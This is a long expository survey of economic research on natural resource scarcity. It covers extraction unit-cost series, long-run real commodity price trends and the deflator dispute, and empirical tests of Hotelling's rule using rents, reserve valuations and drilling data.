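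Norgaard's remedy was to look at the deposits themselves. His earlier study, *Resource Scarcity and New Technology in U.S. Petroleum Development*, describes how the industry more than doubled production between 1939 and 1968 while moving to deeper and smaller deposits and eventually offshore. A falling cost under those conditions would be much better evidence that technology had improved than a falling cost alone.

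Technical progress also has a cost. Barnett and Morse conceded this in a footnote, but doubted that all spending on research should count as a cost to society, partly because research is "enjoyable". Norgaard was not persuaded, and wanted economists to estimate what society had spent on schooling, research and adapting to new methods in order to keep extraction costs down. Much of that spending benefits every industry, so it is hard to know how much to attribute to mining, and Barnett and Morse offered no estimate. Their figures show that miners and farmers needed less labour and capital per unit of output, but not that the whole economy overcame depletion at a falling total cost.

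### The fuels turn in the 1970s

Later economists extended the cost series and at first found similar results. Barnett himself updated it to 1970 and again found that labour per unit of output had fallen in farming and mining, while labour and capital combined had fallen more slowly. Johnson and Bennett (1980), in *Increasing resource scarcity*, compared the growth of unit costs after 1957 with the earlier record and found that scarcity was mostly still decreasing. In *Natural resource scarcity* (1980), they and Frederick Bell covered all four sectors and selected commodities, and concluded that the evidence did not support government action on the grounds of increasing scarcity alone.

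Hall and Hall (1984), in *Concepts and Measures of Natural Resource Scarcity*, had data up to 1980 and reached a different conclusion. They fitted this equation to the unit cost of each commodity from 1960:

unit cost = a₁ + a₂D₆₉ + a₃D₇₄ + b₁t + b₂D₆₉t

Here t is time, D₆₉ is 0 before 1969 and 1 from then on, and D₇₄ is 0 before 1974 and 1 from then on. The cost trend is b₁ in the 1960s and b₁ + b₂ from 1969. The coefficient a₃ allows for a single jump in 1974, after the oil embargo and the price increases by OPEC, the cartel of oil-exporting countries.

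The unit costs of coal and of oil and gas fell in the 1960s and rose in the 1970s, when coal's went up by 50%. Both trends were statistically significant. Farm costs kept falling, but more slowly. The unit costs of metals such as copper and lead instead rose in the 1960s and fell in the 1970s. Hall and Hall suspected that this was because the index leaves out the energy that metal producers use.

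Hall and Hall's equation may attribute too much of the rise in costs to depletion. High oil prices made it worthwhile to drill in the Arctic and to force more oil out of old fields, which raises average cost even if no field has become harder to work. Companies would do this over several years, but the equation models OPEC's effect as a single jump, so any gradual effect would be counted in the trend that they interpret as scarcity. Coal and electricity costs had already started to rise before the embargo, which is better evidence for their view.

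### Regulation or a scarce environment

Barnett blamed the rising energy prices of the early 1970s on environmental and safety rules and the business cycle rather than natural scarcity. By the time he wrote *Are Minerals Costing More?* (1981) with van Muiswinkel and Mordecai Shechter, he attributed most or all of the decade's oil scarcity to restrictions and taxes imposed by the governments of oil-producing countries.

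Hall and Hall objected to treating environmental rules as interference. Air and water have a limited capacity to absorb waste, and a power plant's smoke uses up some of it. Before laws such as the Clean Air Act, companies used this capacity for free. On this view, the laws made companies pay for a scarcity that already existed. Hall and Hall added that the 50% rise in coal's unit cost was much larger than Barnett's estimate of the cost of pollution control.

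Barnett and van Muiswinkel agreed with Hall and Hall that damage to air, water and land from producing minerals belonged in the cost of supplying them. But adding it to the series after decades of leaving it out distorts the trend. Suppose producing a tonne of coal takes $20 of labour and capital and does $5 of damage. If a new law makes the company prevent the damage, also at a cost of $5, the recorded cost rises from $20 to $25, although the full cost to society was already $25. Hall and Hall are right that the $5 is a real cost, but its appearance in the accounts does not mean that scarcity increased that year. To know whether it had, economists would need a record of the damage before the law, which the unit cost series does not include.

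### Energy and imports

Mines and farms can also save labour by burning more fuel, which a count of labour and capital alone would miss. Barnett and van Muiswinkel answered that net output already allows for this. Suppose a mine sells ore worth $100 and spends $90 on labour and capital and $10 on fuel. It then replaces some workers with diesel machines, and spends $70 on labour and capital and $30 on fuel. Measured against total sales, the use of labour and capital appears to fall by 22%. But net output, which is sales minus fuel, also falls from $90 to $70, so the ratio of labour and capital to net output does not change. This works only if the price of fuel reflects its full cost, including any damage from burning it.

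Cleveland's *Natural Resource Scarcity and Economic Growth Revisited* measures energy use directly in American mining, forestry, fishing and farming. Summarizing the results, Krautkraemer reports that mining output per unit of energy rose from 1919 to the mid-1950s and then fell to half its peak. So in the decades when mineral costs fell fastest, mines were using less energy, as well as less labour and capital, per unit of output, and the objection does little to weaken Barnett and Morse's main finding. The objection is more serious for mining after the mid-1950s and for farming, where output per unit of energy fell between 1910 and 1973.

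Imports can lower a country's average extraction cost even if no mine becomes more efficient. Suppose two mines with equal output need four and eight days' work per tonne, for an average of six. If the worse mine closes and foreign ore replaces its output, the domestic average drops to four. The United States changed from a net exporter of minerals to a net importer in the 1920s and 1930s, just as its mineral costs were falling quickly.

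Barnett denied that the switch proved American minerals were scarce. He joked that this was like concluding that adults cannot mow lawns because teenagers do it for them. A country may import ore simply because foreign ore is cheaper. His later update, which included other regions, showed similar declines in costs. Norgaard still thought that economists were changing the question. They asked whether American minerals were scarce and then answered that Americans could buy foreign ones, which leaves open whether minerals are becoming scarce worldwide.

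National figures can also exaggerate global scarcity. American oil became more expensive to produce in the 1970s, but Barnett and colleagues put the cost of finding, developing and producing oil in the Middle East at less than $1 a barrel, against a selling price of $30.

### A record of the past

Unit cost is an average over the mines already working, so it can be slow to reflect growing scarcity. If nine mines produce at $20 a tonne and a new one of the same size at $60, the average is only $24, although the next tonne may cost $60. The measure also ignores how much ore remains, as in the hypothetical mine with two grades of ore, and Brown and Field criticised it as backward-looking.

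Johnson, Bell and Bennett defended unit cost as the most practical measure, with better data than its rivals and adequate checks on its theoretical weaknesses. Hall and Hall thought its suitability depended on the resource. If a higher rate of output raises cost, but today's extraction neither makes later extraction harder nor uses up a fixed stock, price equals average cost, so unit cost leaves out no part of the price. But strip-mined coal of uniform quality could cost the same per tonne until it ran out, so unit cost would not show that it was becoming scarce.

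Collecting and publishing figures also takes time. Johnson, Bell and Bennett published their reassuring conclusion in 1980, but their data stopped in the early 1970s. When they published it, the cost of American coal had been rising for most of a decade.

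## Long-run records of real commodity prices

Unlike unit costs, market prices are available almost at once and include any scarcity rent as well as the cost of extraction. Economists have collected real prices for dozens of commodities, many going back to 1850, and still disagree about whether resources have become cheaper or more expensive. They disagree mainly about which years to compare, what shape of trend to fit, how much weight to give each commodity and how to adjust for inflation, and seldom about the recorded prices.

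### The prices behind most of the studies

In 1962 Neal Potter and Francis Christy published *Trends in Natural Resource Commodities*, which covers US prices, output, trade and employment from 1870 to 1957. It came from Resources for the Future, the institute that also produced Barnett and Morse's book. Robert Manthy extended the figures in 1978, and Howie continued 12 of the mineral series for another two decades in *Real Prices for Selected Mineral Commodities, 1870–1997*. Much of what economists believe about resource prices is based on these tables.

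The first studies were mildly reassuring. Barnett and Morse found no rising trend in real mineral prices up to 1957. *Trends in Real Prices of Representative Mineral Commodities, 1890-1957* compared seven minerals and found that aluminium, sulphur and copper had become much cheaper over the period, while pig iron and petroleum had changed little. Only coal and cement had become much more expensive, even though they had the strongest reserves of the seven.

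V. Kerry Smith then extended the price record to 1973 and concluded in *Measuring natural resource scarcity* (1978) that the evidence could not settle whether resources were becoming scarcer. A year later he reported that he had found no stable price trend for minerals as a group since 1900, so he wanted economists to study one commodity at a time.

### Slade's U-shaped curves

In *Trends in Nonrenewable Natural-Resource Commodity Prices*, Slade (1982) examined the prices of aluminium, copper, iron, lead, nickel, silver, tin, zinc, coal, natural gas and petroleum from 1870, or the earliest year available, to 1978. Seven of the eleven series came from Manthy, and Slade deflated them all with the US wholesale price index.

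Slade suspected that a U-shaped curve would describe prices better than a straight line. In theory, a price can follow a U shape when technical progress at first outweighs the decline in ore quality and later falls behind it, and copper seemed to fit. The average American copper ore contained about 5% metal in 1900 and 0.7% by the 1970s. The real price still fell until about 1940, because large earth-moving machines made it possible to strip-mine poor ore, and froth flotation, which uses bubbles to separate metal-bearing particles from crushed rock, made it cheap to process. By then the industry had gained most of the benefit of both, and no comparable advance followed.

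Slade fitted two equations to each commodity and to Manthy's index of all minerals:

straight line: price = a + bt

curve: price = a + bt + ct²

Here t is the year, and if c is positive, the curve bends upwards. The straight lines showed no common trend, since some rose, some fell, and only seven of the twelve slopes were statistically significant. In the fitted curves, c was positive in all twelve cases and significant in all but lead's. Slade concluded that all eleven prices had passed their low points and that these resources were becoming scarce.

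A curve of this kind reaches its minimum when t equals −b/2c. With Slade's coefficients, the minimum falls at about 1893 for tin, 1918 for coal and petroleum, 1936 for copper and 1962 for aluminium. Averaging minerals with such different turning points hides the bend, which is why the index for all minerals looked almost flat.

The U-shape would also explain Smith's unstable trends. Suppose a price falls from $100 to $50 over 50 years, then returns to $100 over the next 50, along a smooth curve. A straight line fitted to the first half falls by $1 a year, one fitted to the second half rises by $1 a year, and one fitted to the whole century is flat. Economists studying different periods could therefore report falling, rising or unchanged scarcity, even if they all calculated the trends correctly. Smith's slope for minerals did start negative and rise to zero as he added later years.

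Slade's results were weaker than "eleven out of twelve" suggests. She tested only for a bend in the predicted direction and accepted a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) as low as 1.3. Only six of the twelve reach the usual threshold of about 2. Her data also ended in 1978, after a decade of oil shocks and commodity booms, and high prices in the final years of a series pull the end of a fitted curve upwards.

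With eight more years of data, Schmidt (1988), in *Hotelling's Rule Repealed?*, found no significant trend in the real prices of copper, iron, lead, zinc or oil between 1870 and 1986, partly because most of the increase in the oil price had been reversed. Moazzami and Anderson (1994), using data up to 1988, again found the U-shape for most of Slade's commodities. But *Depletable Resources*, a guide to the literature that draws heavily on Jeffrey Krautkraemer's 1998 survey, notes that the coefficients of the curve vary widely with the years included, which is a reason to doubt that the U-shape is real.

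### Random walks and sudden breaks

A price can also appear to have a trend when it has none. In a random walk, this year's price is last year's price plus a random change, and nothing pulls it back to a long-run path. If the yearly change is typically 15% in either direction, about one such price in three will nearly triple or fall by almost two-thirds, or more, over 50 years. A line drawn through any of these prices will show a convincing rise or fall.

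Economists test for this by asking whether the effect of a shock ever wears off. John Livernois's review, *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, covers several rounds of the debate. Berck and Roberts (1996) extended the data for most of Slade's commodities to 1991 and found that most of the prices behaved like random walks. This removed the statistical basis for saying that the prices had turned upwards permanently.

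Detecting a trend takes far more data if the price follows a random walk than if it keeps returning to its trend. Suppose a price rises by 1% a year. If it keeps returning to its trend, with unrelated yearly deviations of about 30%, 35 years of data are enough to make the estimated trend twice its standard error. If it follows a random walk with yearly changes of 15%, the same precision requires 900 years of data. These numbers are invented, but commodity prices are volatile enough for the problem to be real.

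Ahrens and Sharma (1997) thought that a few big events might have misled Berck and Roberts. The standard test can fail to reject a random walk even when a price reliably returns to its trend, if that trend jumped once. After allowing for breaks at the Depression and at the start and end of the Second World War, Ahrens and Sharma rejected the random walk for six of the eleven commodities. Lee, List and Strazicich (2006) estimated the break dates from the data and rejected the random walk for all eleven. Between the breaks, they found more falling trends than rising ones.

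Breaks can change the apparent direction of a price trend. Suppose a price falls by 1% every year for a century, except that it doubles in year 50. A single straight line fitted to its logarithm is flat, but a line that allows for a break in that year falls on both sides of it. If the price doubled because the best ore had run out, a study that reports only those two falling trends omits the most important evidence of scarcity in the record. Nobody can extend the trends with confidence either, because nobody knows when the next jump will come.

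Five groups of researchers, from Slade to Lee, List and Strazicich, studied largely the same commodities. They reached different conclusions mainly because they made different assumptions about how prices change over time.

### Which years and which commodities

A wider record helps show how much the choice of years matters. Jacks (2017), in *From Boom to Bust*, collected prices for 40 commodities, from beef to zinc. Most of the series begin in 1850, and none begins after 1900. Jacks deflated them with the US consumer price index and estimated a trend for each, excluding swings that last less than 70 years. The table gives the change in each trend up to 2015.

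| Commodity | Since 1850 | Since 1900 | Since 1950 | Since 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | – | +339% | +152% | +82% |
| Natural gas | – | +92% | +370% | +79% |
| Coal | +54% | +71% | +23% | −4% |
| Copper | −54% | −29% | +7% | 0% |
| Nickel | −88% | −50% | +15% | −8% |
| Silver | −63% | −25% | +67% | +12% |
| Tin | +31% | +8% | −28% | −32% |
| Iron ore | – | −24% | −11% | −39% |
| Aluminium | – | −90% | −57% | −47% |

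Copper, nickel and silver became cheaper if the comparison starts in 1900 and more expensive if it starts in 1950. Tin did the opposite. These trends already exclude shorter swings, so comparing the actual prices in two years is even less reliable.

The best-known comparison of that kind is the economist Julian Simon's bet with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, which Simon won when five metals became cheaper between 1980 and 1990. Kirchner (2025), in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, reran the bet with Jacks's latest data, which go up to 2024, and found that the index for all commodities was still below its 1980 level. Jacks (2024), in an update of *From boom to bust*, estimated that real commodity prices had risen by 16% between 1975 and 2023. Both findings can be true because Kirchner's comparison starts in 1980, when oil was extremely expensive.

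Over longer periods, Jacks's update, which covers 42 commodities, gives a rise of 41% since 1900, or 0.28% a year, and of 47% since 1950, or 0.53% a year. These figures are averages weighted by the value of each commodity's production in 1975, and the result depends heavily on the weights. Jacks's first version, which had 30 commodities and used weights from 2011, gave a rise of 252% since 1900, according to *160-year study of real commodity prices sees beginning of the end*, a report by the news site Mining.com. Jacks considers the 2011 weights unsatisfactory because they count most heavily the goods whose prices have risen most. Equal weights aren't much better, since rye would then matter as much as petroleum, whose production was worth over 500 times more.

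Leaving fuels out of a price index can reverse its trend. The Minneapolis Fed's *The Optimal Extraction of Exhaustible Resources* (2014) describes an index of 11 metals and fuels that rose by 0.19% a year, which the Fed's economists did not consider significant growth. Without oil and coal, which had 84% of the weight, the index fell by 1.18% a year.

The selection of goods also explains much of a well-known disagreement. Cashin and McDermott (2002) found that real commodity prices had fallen by about 1% a year since the middle of the nineteenth century, while Jacks found a slight rise. Cashin and McDermott's index included metals and industrial farm materials such as cotton, but no fuels, and weighted each good by its share of world imports. Prices of these farm materials are among those that have fallen most. In Jacks's data, the trend price of cotton has fallen by 70% since 1900, and that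 of wool by 79%. An average that combines farm goods with minerals can therefore fall even if every mineral is becoming more expensive.

### The deflator dispute

All of these results also depend on the price index used to remove inflation. According to Livernois, the usual indexes overstate inflation because they include new products late, miss some improvements in quality, and underestimate how much buyers switch away from goods that become more expensive.

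If the price index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, a real price that appears flat over 100 years has actually risen to about 2.7 times its starting level, and one that appears to have halved has risen by about 35%.

Svedberg and Tilton (2003) applied such corrections to the price of copper from 1870 to 2000. The real price had a significant downward trend with an ordinary deflator, but with a corrected one it had either no trend or a significant upward trend, depending on the size of the correction. They concluded that real prices give less support than most people assume to the idea that resources are becoming more plentiful.

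*Depletion and the Long-Run Availability of Mineral Commodities* (Tilton, 2001) had earlier plotted the price of petroleum from 1870 to 1997 with no correction and with corrections of 0.75 and 1.25 percentage points a year. Over those 127 years, the smaller correction multiplies the 1997 price relative to the 1870 price by about 2.6, and the larger one by about 4.8. The choice between two plausible corrections therefore has a larger effect on the measured change in price than most of the price movements that economists are trying to explain.

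Svedberg and Tilton (2011), in a reply with the same title, credited Cuddington's *Long-term trends in the Real real prices of primary commodities* (2010) with several important extensions of their method. One was to fit the trend to the logarithm of the price, which measures growth in per cent a year. Correcting for bias in the price index then only requires adding it to the measured trend. If copper's real price appears to fall by 0.6% a year and the index overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, the price is actually rising by about 0.4% a year.

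Correcting Jacks's trends by one percentage point a year turns copper's 29% fall between 1900 and 2015 into a rise of about 124%, and the index's 41% rise up to 2023 into a nearly fivefold increase. Aluminium's price still falls, by 68% instead of 90%, and wool's is still down by about a third. The dispute therefore matters most for prices whose measured trend is close to flat, including those of many metals.

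Jacks acknowledged that a bias in the consumer price index would make real commodity prices appear to rise less than they did, and found that other standard indexes gave similar results. But those indexes are a weak check if they all miss the same improvements in quality. Nobody knows, however, whether the error was one point in every year since 1870. Subtracting one point throughout assumes that statisticians missed as much improvement in lamps and ploughs as they later missed in computers.

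Dividing a mineral's price by the hourly wage gives its cost in hours of work, without the need for a price index. The comparison of seven minerals between 1890 and 1957 also used wages, and the declines were larger than with a general deflator. But wages rise as workers become more productive, so a metal can cost fewer hours of work while becoming more expensive relative to everything else people buy.

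### Trends, cycles and booms

Even with a perfect deflator, an economist who sees a price rise for ten years has to decide whether it will last. Jacks separated three kinds of movement by their length:

logarithm of real price = trend + cycle + short-run movement

The trend covers price movements that take more than 70 years, the cycle covers those that take 20 to 70 years, and the short-run part covers anything faster. Jacks found 91 complete cycles in which the price rose at least 20% above trend. In most of them, the price peaked 10 to 20 years after the cycle began, at 20% to 50% above trend, and the cycle ended within 35 years. The short-run part contained 326 booms. Most lasted no more than a year, and they were often steeper than the cycles, with typical price increases of 25% to 75%.

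Jacks attributes the cycles mainly to periods when large countries industrialised and built cities faster than mines and wells could expand. High prices then led companies to explore and build, and the new supply brought prices back to the trend or below it. A VoxEU article on 15 commodities from 1870 to 2015 also attributes price booms to demand from rapid industrialisation, and treats China's recent effect as the latest case. In such a cycle, there is a real shortage of production capacity, rather than of ore, for a decade or more.

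The price rise of the 2000s shows how easily a cycle can be mistaken for a trend. According to Livernois, the real price of copper rose by 26% a year between 2001 and 2007, quadrupling in six years. He doubted that mineral prices had begun a lasting rise, since Hotelling's rule could not justify such fast growth. In Jacks's update, the cycle began in 1996, peaked in 2010 and was near its low point by 2023. Part of the rise was a recovery from prices around 2000 that were the lowest in years, and in some cases in decades.

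Telling the three apart can take many decades of data, although a few years after the peak are usually enough to recognise a boom. One complete cycle takes up to about 35 years in most cases, so economists need at least 70 years of data to see two cycles and check whether prices return to the same level. Since some cycles last nearly 70 years, a cautious economist would want about 140. The World Bank's Balatti (2025) dated the turning points of 27 commodity prices between 1970 and 2024. This record is useful for studying short swings, but it covers fewer than two of the cycles in Jacks's index.

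Even more than a century of prices may be too little to estimate the trend reliably. With data up to 2015, Jacks estimated that real prices had risen by 0.18% a year since 1900. Adding data up to 2023 and two more commodities raised the estimate by more than half, to 0.28%. Jacks's method is also least reliable near the end of the record, where it can use only earlier prices, and that is the period that matters most to anyone looking for a warning of scarcity. The method will divide any long, wandering series into a trend and cycles, even a random walk, so finding cycles does not prove that the next one will resemble the last.

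### Minerals, fuels and timber

The evidence for rising prices is strongest for oil and natural gas. In Jacks's data, their prices trend upward whether measured from 1900, 1950 or 1975, and correcting the deflator would make the increases larger. Coal prices have risen since 1900 but not since 1975. These increases are harder to attribute to geology. Jacks notes that the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulated oil production in Texas, largely determined the world oil price until 1973, and OPEC has restricted output since then.

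The US Geological Survey found that the prices of metals and other minerals fell in constant dollars during the twentieth century, while the quantity used in the United States rose from 93 million tonnes in 1900 to 2,900 million in 1998. That is hard to reconcile with severe scarcity, even if a better deflator would remove some of the decline. But individual minerals did not all follow this trend. In *Do Commodities Get Cheaper Over Time?*, Brian Potter (2026) looked at more than 100 commodities. In a passage quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, he reports that minerals tended to become slightly cheaper, although 15 of them more than doubled in price, and that increases have become more common in recent decades.

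Timber has the thinnest record of the three. It was the one exception in Barnett and Morse's price series, as in their cost series, and became more expensive while minerals did not. Jacks's 2017 study of 40 commodities did not include it, though *From boom to bust* now covers sawlogs. A simple theory of exhaustion would predict the reverse of the early American record, because trees grow back and ore does not. Timber may have become more expensive because loggers were cutting old forests much faster than new ones could grow, which would make it behave for a time like a fixed stock.

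## Statistical tests of Hotelling's rule

Under Hotelling's rule, scarcity rent rather than price should grow at the rate of interest. Hardly anyone can observe that rent, so even a century of price records cannot show whether the rule is right. Economists who want to test it have to estimate the rent or find a proxy for it.

The obvious way to estimate rent is to subtract an estimated extraction cost from the price, but a small error in the cost can then cause a large error in the rent. If a metal sells for $100 and costs $90 to extract, the rent is $10, but an economist who overestimates the cost by 5% will put it at $5.50. The gap between price and cost can also include a monopolist's markup or the extra amount buyers pay while there are too few mines, and both are hard to separate from rent. *On the Empirical Significance of the Hotelling Rule*, John Livernois's review of the tests, explains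 that rent should grow at less than the rate of interest when extraction leaves poorer ore behind, so economists have to assume how costs depend on depletion before they can say how fast rent should grow. If the test then fails, either the rule or the assumption may be wrong.

### Price growth and interest rates

If extraction cost nothing, price and rent would be the same, and the price would rise at the rate of interest. Geoffrey Heal and Michael Barrow (1980) compared metal prices with interest rates and found that, contrary to the simple theory, prices responded to changes in the interest rate and not to its level. *Economics of Metals in the Long Run* (Peyret and Gonand, 2024) lists their study among several that failed to confirm rising resource prices.

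If extraction has a constant cost, Hotelling's rule implies that the price grows at the interest rate times the rent's share of the price, so slow price growth does not refute the rule. Economists at the Minneapolis Fed found that their index rose 0.19% a year and concluded that Hotelling's theory fails to account for actual price trends. But if the real interest rate was 3%, a rent of about 6% of the price would have produced the same growth.

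Lin and Wagner (2007), in *Steady-state growth in a Hotelling model of resource extraction*, asked whether even a flat price could be consistent with the theory. They had World Bank data on 14 minerals from 1970 to 2004, and from 1974 onwards none of the 14 prices showed significant growth. Their model has one equation for cost and one for demand:

unit cost = C × X^β × e^(−γt)

price = A × E^(−η) × e^(αt)

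Here X is the total amount extracted so far and E is the amount extracted this year. Each 1% increase in X raises the unit cost by β%, because miners have used up the easier ore. Better technology lowers the cost at the rate γ. In the demand equation, η measures how much the price falls when more of the mineral reaches the market, and α measures how fast demand grows. The cost stays constant if X grows at the rate γ/β, and the price stays constant if E grows at the rate α/η. In a steady state X and E grow at the same rate, so a constant price requires γ/β = α/η.

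Suppose β is 0.5 and technology reduces costs by 2% a year. Total extraction can then grow by 4% a year while the unit cost stays at, say, $50. At 5% interest, the model gives a constant rent of $20 and a constant price of $70. Owners are still willing to wait because a tonne left in the ground saves $1 a year in later extraction costs, which is 5% of $20. The rule, adjusted for depletion, holds every year even though the rent and the price stay constant.

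Lin and Wagner estimated the parameters for each mineral and could not reject the equality for nine of the 14. They dropped silver because its estimated demand curve sloped upwards, and described the model as valid for the other eight, which were copper, iron, lead, nickel, oil, natural gas and two kinds of coal. This seems generous, because the model needs growing demand to absorb growing output at a constant price, and in their preferred estimates α is negative for all 14 minerals, which means demand at any given price was shrinking. For oil, γ/β is about 0.2 and α/η is about −1, so oil passes the test only because the estimates are too imprecise to tell these values apart. Lin and Wagner also concede that their model assumes extraction can grow for ever, which is impossible on a finite planet.

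Two studies in Livernois's review measured technology and depletion separately, which Barnett and Morse's cost index could not do. Pierre Lasserre and Pierre Ouellette (1988) estimated that better technology alone would have raised productivity in Canadian asbestos mining by 76% between 1953 and 1982, but poorer ore reduced the gain to 13%. John Cuddington and Diana Moss (2001) estimated that the cost of finding natural gas would have risen by 22% a year without new technology, instead of the 2.7% a year by which it rose. Technology therefore slightly more than offset depletion in asbestos and offset most of it in gas. Flat prices are unsurprising under these conditions, but they are weak evidence about whether owners were following Hotelling's rule.

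### Rent estimated from costs

Canadian nickel looked like a good case for estimating rent directly, because the International Nickel Corporation (Inco) set the world price from the 1950s to the 1970s and could be studied without modelling its rivals. K. R. Stollery (1983) estimated the company's demand and costs for 1947 to 1974 and subtracted marginal cost from marginal revenue, the appropriate calculation for a monopolist. The resulting rent was small but grew fairly steadily, as the rule requires.

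Robert Cairns then noticed that Stollery's rent was a nearly constant share of the price. A company that ignored the future and added a fixed percentage to its costs would have produced the same pattern, and neither economist could rule that out. Gregory Ellis and Robert Halvorsen (2002) later separated the effects of market power and scarcity. They found a large gap between price and marginal cost, but most of it came from Inco's market power. The part due to scarcity was close to Cairns's 1981 estimate of at most 5% of the metal's value. Known Canadian reserves were then about 70 times yearly extraction, so theory would also predict a low rent.

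Scott Farrow (1985) obtained confidential monthly data from an underground mine for 1975 to 1981. He estimated the mine's marginal cost, subtracted it from the market price, and fitted an equation of this kind:

change in rent = r × rent + effects of depletion and other constraints

Under Hotelling's rule, the estimate of r should equal the rate of interest, but it was negative in all of the many versions Farrow tried. Denise Young (1992) found that data from 14 Canadian copper mines were also inconsistent with the rule, and Robert Halvorsen and Tim Smith (1991) strongly rejected it for the Canadian metal mining industry as a whole.

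Errors in the estimated rent may explain some of these failures. If an economist overestimates the rent in March, the estimate for April will probably be lower, even if the true rent has risen. In the equation, that drop counts as a real fall in rent, so random errors push the estimate of r downwards. The effect could be large when rent is a small difference between two uncertain numbers.

Using a price paid for the resource itself avoids the problem. In the US Pacific Northwest, logging companies bid at public auctions for the right to cut old-growth forest. The trees are several hundred years old, so they are a fixed stock on any commercial timescale, and the winning bid is close to a pure rent. Livernois, Henry Thille and Xianqiang Zhang (2006) used these bids in an equation like Farrow's, adjusted for the value of the land under the trees. The implied interest rate was a believable 8.6%,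 and they could not reject the rule.

This is the most favourable result in the literature. It comes from almost the only study with direct observations of rent, which suggests that poor measurement partly explains why the rule failed other tests. But the bids were so volatile that the test had little power to reject the rule even if it were false. Livernois adds that loggers probably had a stable idea of the amount and quality of the remaining old forest, whereas miners keep learning about their ore.

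### What investors pay for reserves

Merton Miller and Charles Upton (1985) found a way to test the rule without following rent over time. Under the rule, the rent on a barrel of oil grows at the rate investors use to discount it, so its present value equals today's rent no matter when the owner sells the barrel. If oil sells for $30 and costs $10 to extract, a field with a million barrels should be worth $20 million, even if extraction takes 30 years. Miller and Upton called this the Hotelling valuation principle.

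Companies rarely publish the prices at which oil in the ground changes hands. Miller and Upton therefore took the stock market values of US oil and gas producers, adjusted for their other assets and debts, and compared the value of a barrel of reserves with its net price:

value per barrel = a + b × (price − extraction cost)

The coefficient b should equal 1, while a allows for costs that rise with depletion or faster extraction. Miller and Upton found a b of about 0.9, too close to 1 to reject the principle, and economists often cite this as the rule's best result. But in a second paper published the same year, they used updated data and found a b of about 0.5.

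Morris Adelman (1993) studied actual sales of oil reserves and also got about 0.5. He noted that oil companies, as a rule of thumb, valued a developed barrel in the ground at about half its price after operating costs, royalties and taxes. He declared Hotelling's rule and the valuation principle "thoroughly discredited". For gold mines, Cairns and Graham Davis (1998) found about 0.7.

Davis and Cairns (1999) explained the shortfall for oil by physical limits on extraction, regulation and slow price growth. A simplified version shows how this works. Suppose the pressure in a field lets its owner extract a fraction k of the remaining oil each year, and the net price stays constant. At an interest rate r, a barrel in the ground is then worth:

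value per barrel = net price × k / (k + r)

If k and r are both 10%, the barrel is worth half its net price. It would be worth its full net price if the net price rose at the rate of interest, because the owner would lose nothing by waiting, or if the owner could sell all the oil today, because later prices would not matter. A coefficient of 0.5 therefore suggests that investors did not expect net prices to rise as fast as the simple rule requires, and that owners could not sell all their oil at once.

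### The decision to drill

Later evidence from Texas supports the idea that oil producers cannot choose freely when to extract. Anderson, Kellogg and Salant (2018), in *Hotelling under Pressure*, found that drilling responded to oil prices but output from existing wells did not. Their estimates imply that a 10% higher price leads to about 6% more drilling. According to *Oil Prices and Production* (2014), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of an early draft, the data cover 1990 to 2007. A new well produces quickly because the underground pressure is high, and its output then falls as the pressure drops, whatever the price of oil.

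In 1998 and 1999, oil was very cheap, and futures prices implied that its price would rise at a rate well above the interest rate. Owners following Hotelling's simple rule would have stopped pumping and waited, but Texas producers kept pumping.

An example with invented prices shows why this could make sense. Suppose oil sells for $12 today and everyone expects it to cost $15 from next year on. At 10% interest, an owner who could store a barrel and sell it next year would do so, because $15 next year is worth about $13.60 today. But an owner who leaves the barrel in a well can't get it all back next year. It comes out gradually over the rest of the well's life, and if the well yields 10% of its remaining oil a year, the barrel will be worth only $7.50 next year, or about $6.80 today, much less than the $12 the owner could get by selling it now.

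Owners can still choose when to drill, so Anderson, Kellogg and Salant apply the rule to the revenue from a new well minus the cost of drilling it. If a well's future oil is worth $5 million today and drilling costs $3 million, drilling now would earn the owner $2 million. At 10% interest, waiting a year is just as good if the profit will then be $2.2 million. The owner makes the same kind of comparison as Hotelling's mine owner, but is deciding when to add capacity rather than when to sell. When oil prices rise and many owners want to drill, rig owners charge more, which gives some well owners a reason to wait.

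The new version of the rule allows price movements that the simple one rules out. If demand for oil suddenly grows, existing wells cannot produce more, so the price jumps. Drilling then increases and output rises gradually, so traders may reasonably expect the price to fall. Under the simple rule with constant costs, nobody would hold oil whose price they expected to fall. In the drilling model, a high oil price can mean there are too few wells, even if plenty of oil is in the ground.

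The Texas data are good evidence about which decisions respond to price, but they do not show that the profit from undrilled wells grew at the rate of interest. Showing that would again require measuring the profit.

### Did the rule fail, or the assumptions?

Every test of the rule also relies on assumptions about costs, competition, risk and resource owners' expectations. Defenders of the rule can therefore blame a failed test on one of those assumptions, sometimes with evidence.

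Accounting for risk changes the path of rent that the rule predicts. If ore tends to hold its value when other investments do badly, it works as insurance, and owners will accept a return below the rate of interest. In theory, the rent could then stay flat or even fall. Margaret Slade and Henry Thille (1997) added risk to the analysis of the 14 copper mines that Young had used to reject the rule, and they could no longer reject it. They warned against treating this as confirmation. Copper prices were so volatile that the test had very little power, and the estimates implied that mine owners had spread their risks more widely than was plausible. Young and David Ryan (1996) made a similar adjustment for lead, zinc, copper and silver, but it was not enough to reconcile the model with past prices and costs.

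A stronger defence of the rule is that new information keeps changing the rent. In 1987 the US Geological Survey estimated that there was no more than a 5% chance that as much as 222 billion barrels of oil remained to be discovered and developed. Over the next 20 years or so, according to Livernois, the world produced 478 billion barrels and still had more than 1,000 billion in proved reserves. An owner who had believed the estimate would have had to lower the expected rent repeatedly, and these revisions could hide any growth in the rent between them.

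Livernois simulated a price under Hotelling's rule over 100 periods, with improving technology, four unexpected additions to reserves and small random shocks. Someone who saw only the first 50 or 60 periods would have found little sign of the rule. Over the full 100 periods, the price followed a rough U-shape.

If surprises were the main problem, tests based on what investors expected should do better than tests based on what later happened. Ekeland and colleagues say they do, and contrast Miller and Upton's success with Halvorsen and Smith's rejection. But most of the later valuation studies rejected the simple principle, and discoveries made after the valuation cannot explain those rejections. Livernois called these failures a cause for concern. Physical limits on extraction can explain many of them, but a rule that includes those limits no longer predicts that the price of oil minus its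 extraction cost will grow at the interest rate.

Livernois still thinks the rule follows from any model in which companies plan ahead and try to maximise the value of what they own. This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it helps little in interpreting prices. Cairns argued that mining companies do not consider scarcity rent when they decide how much to produce, and that volatile markets, new technology and cost control matter far more to them.

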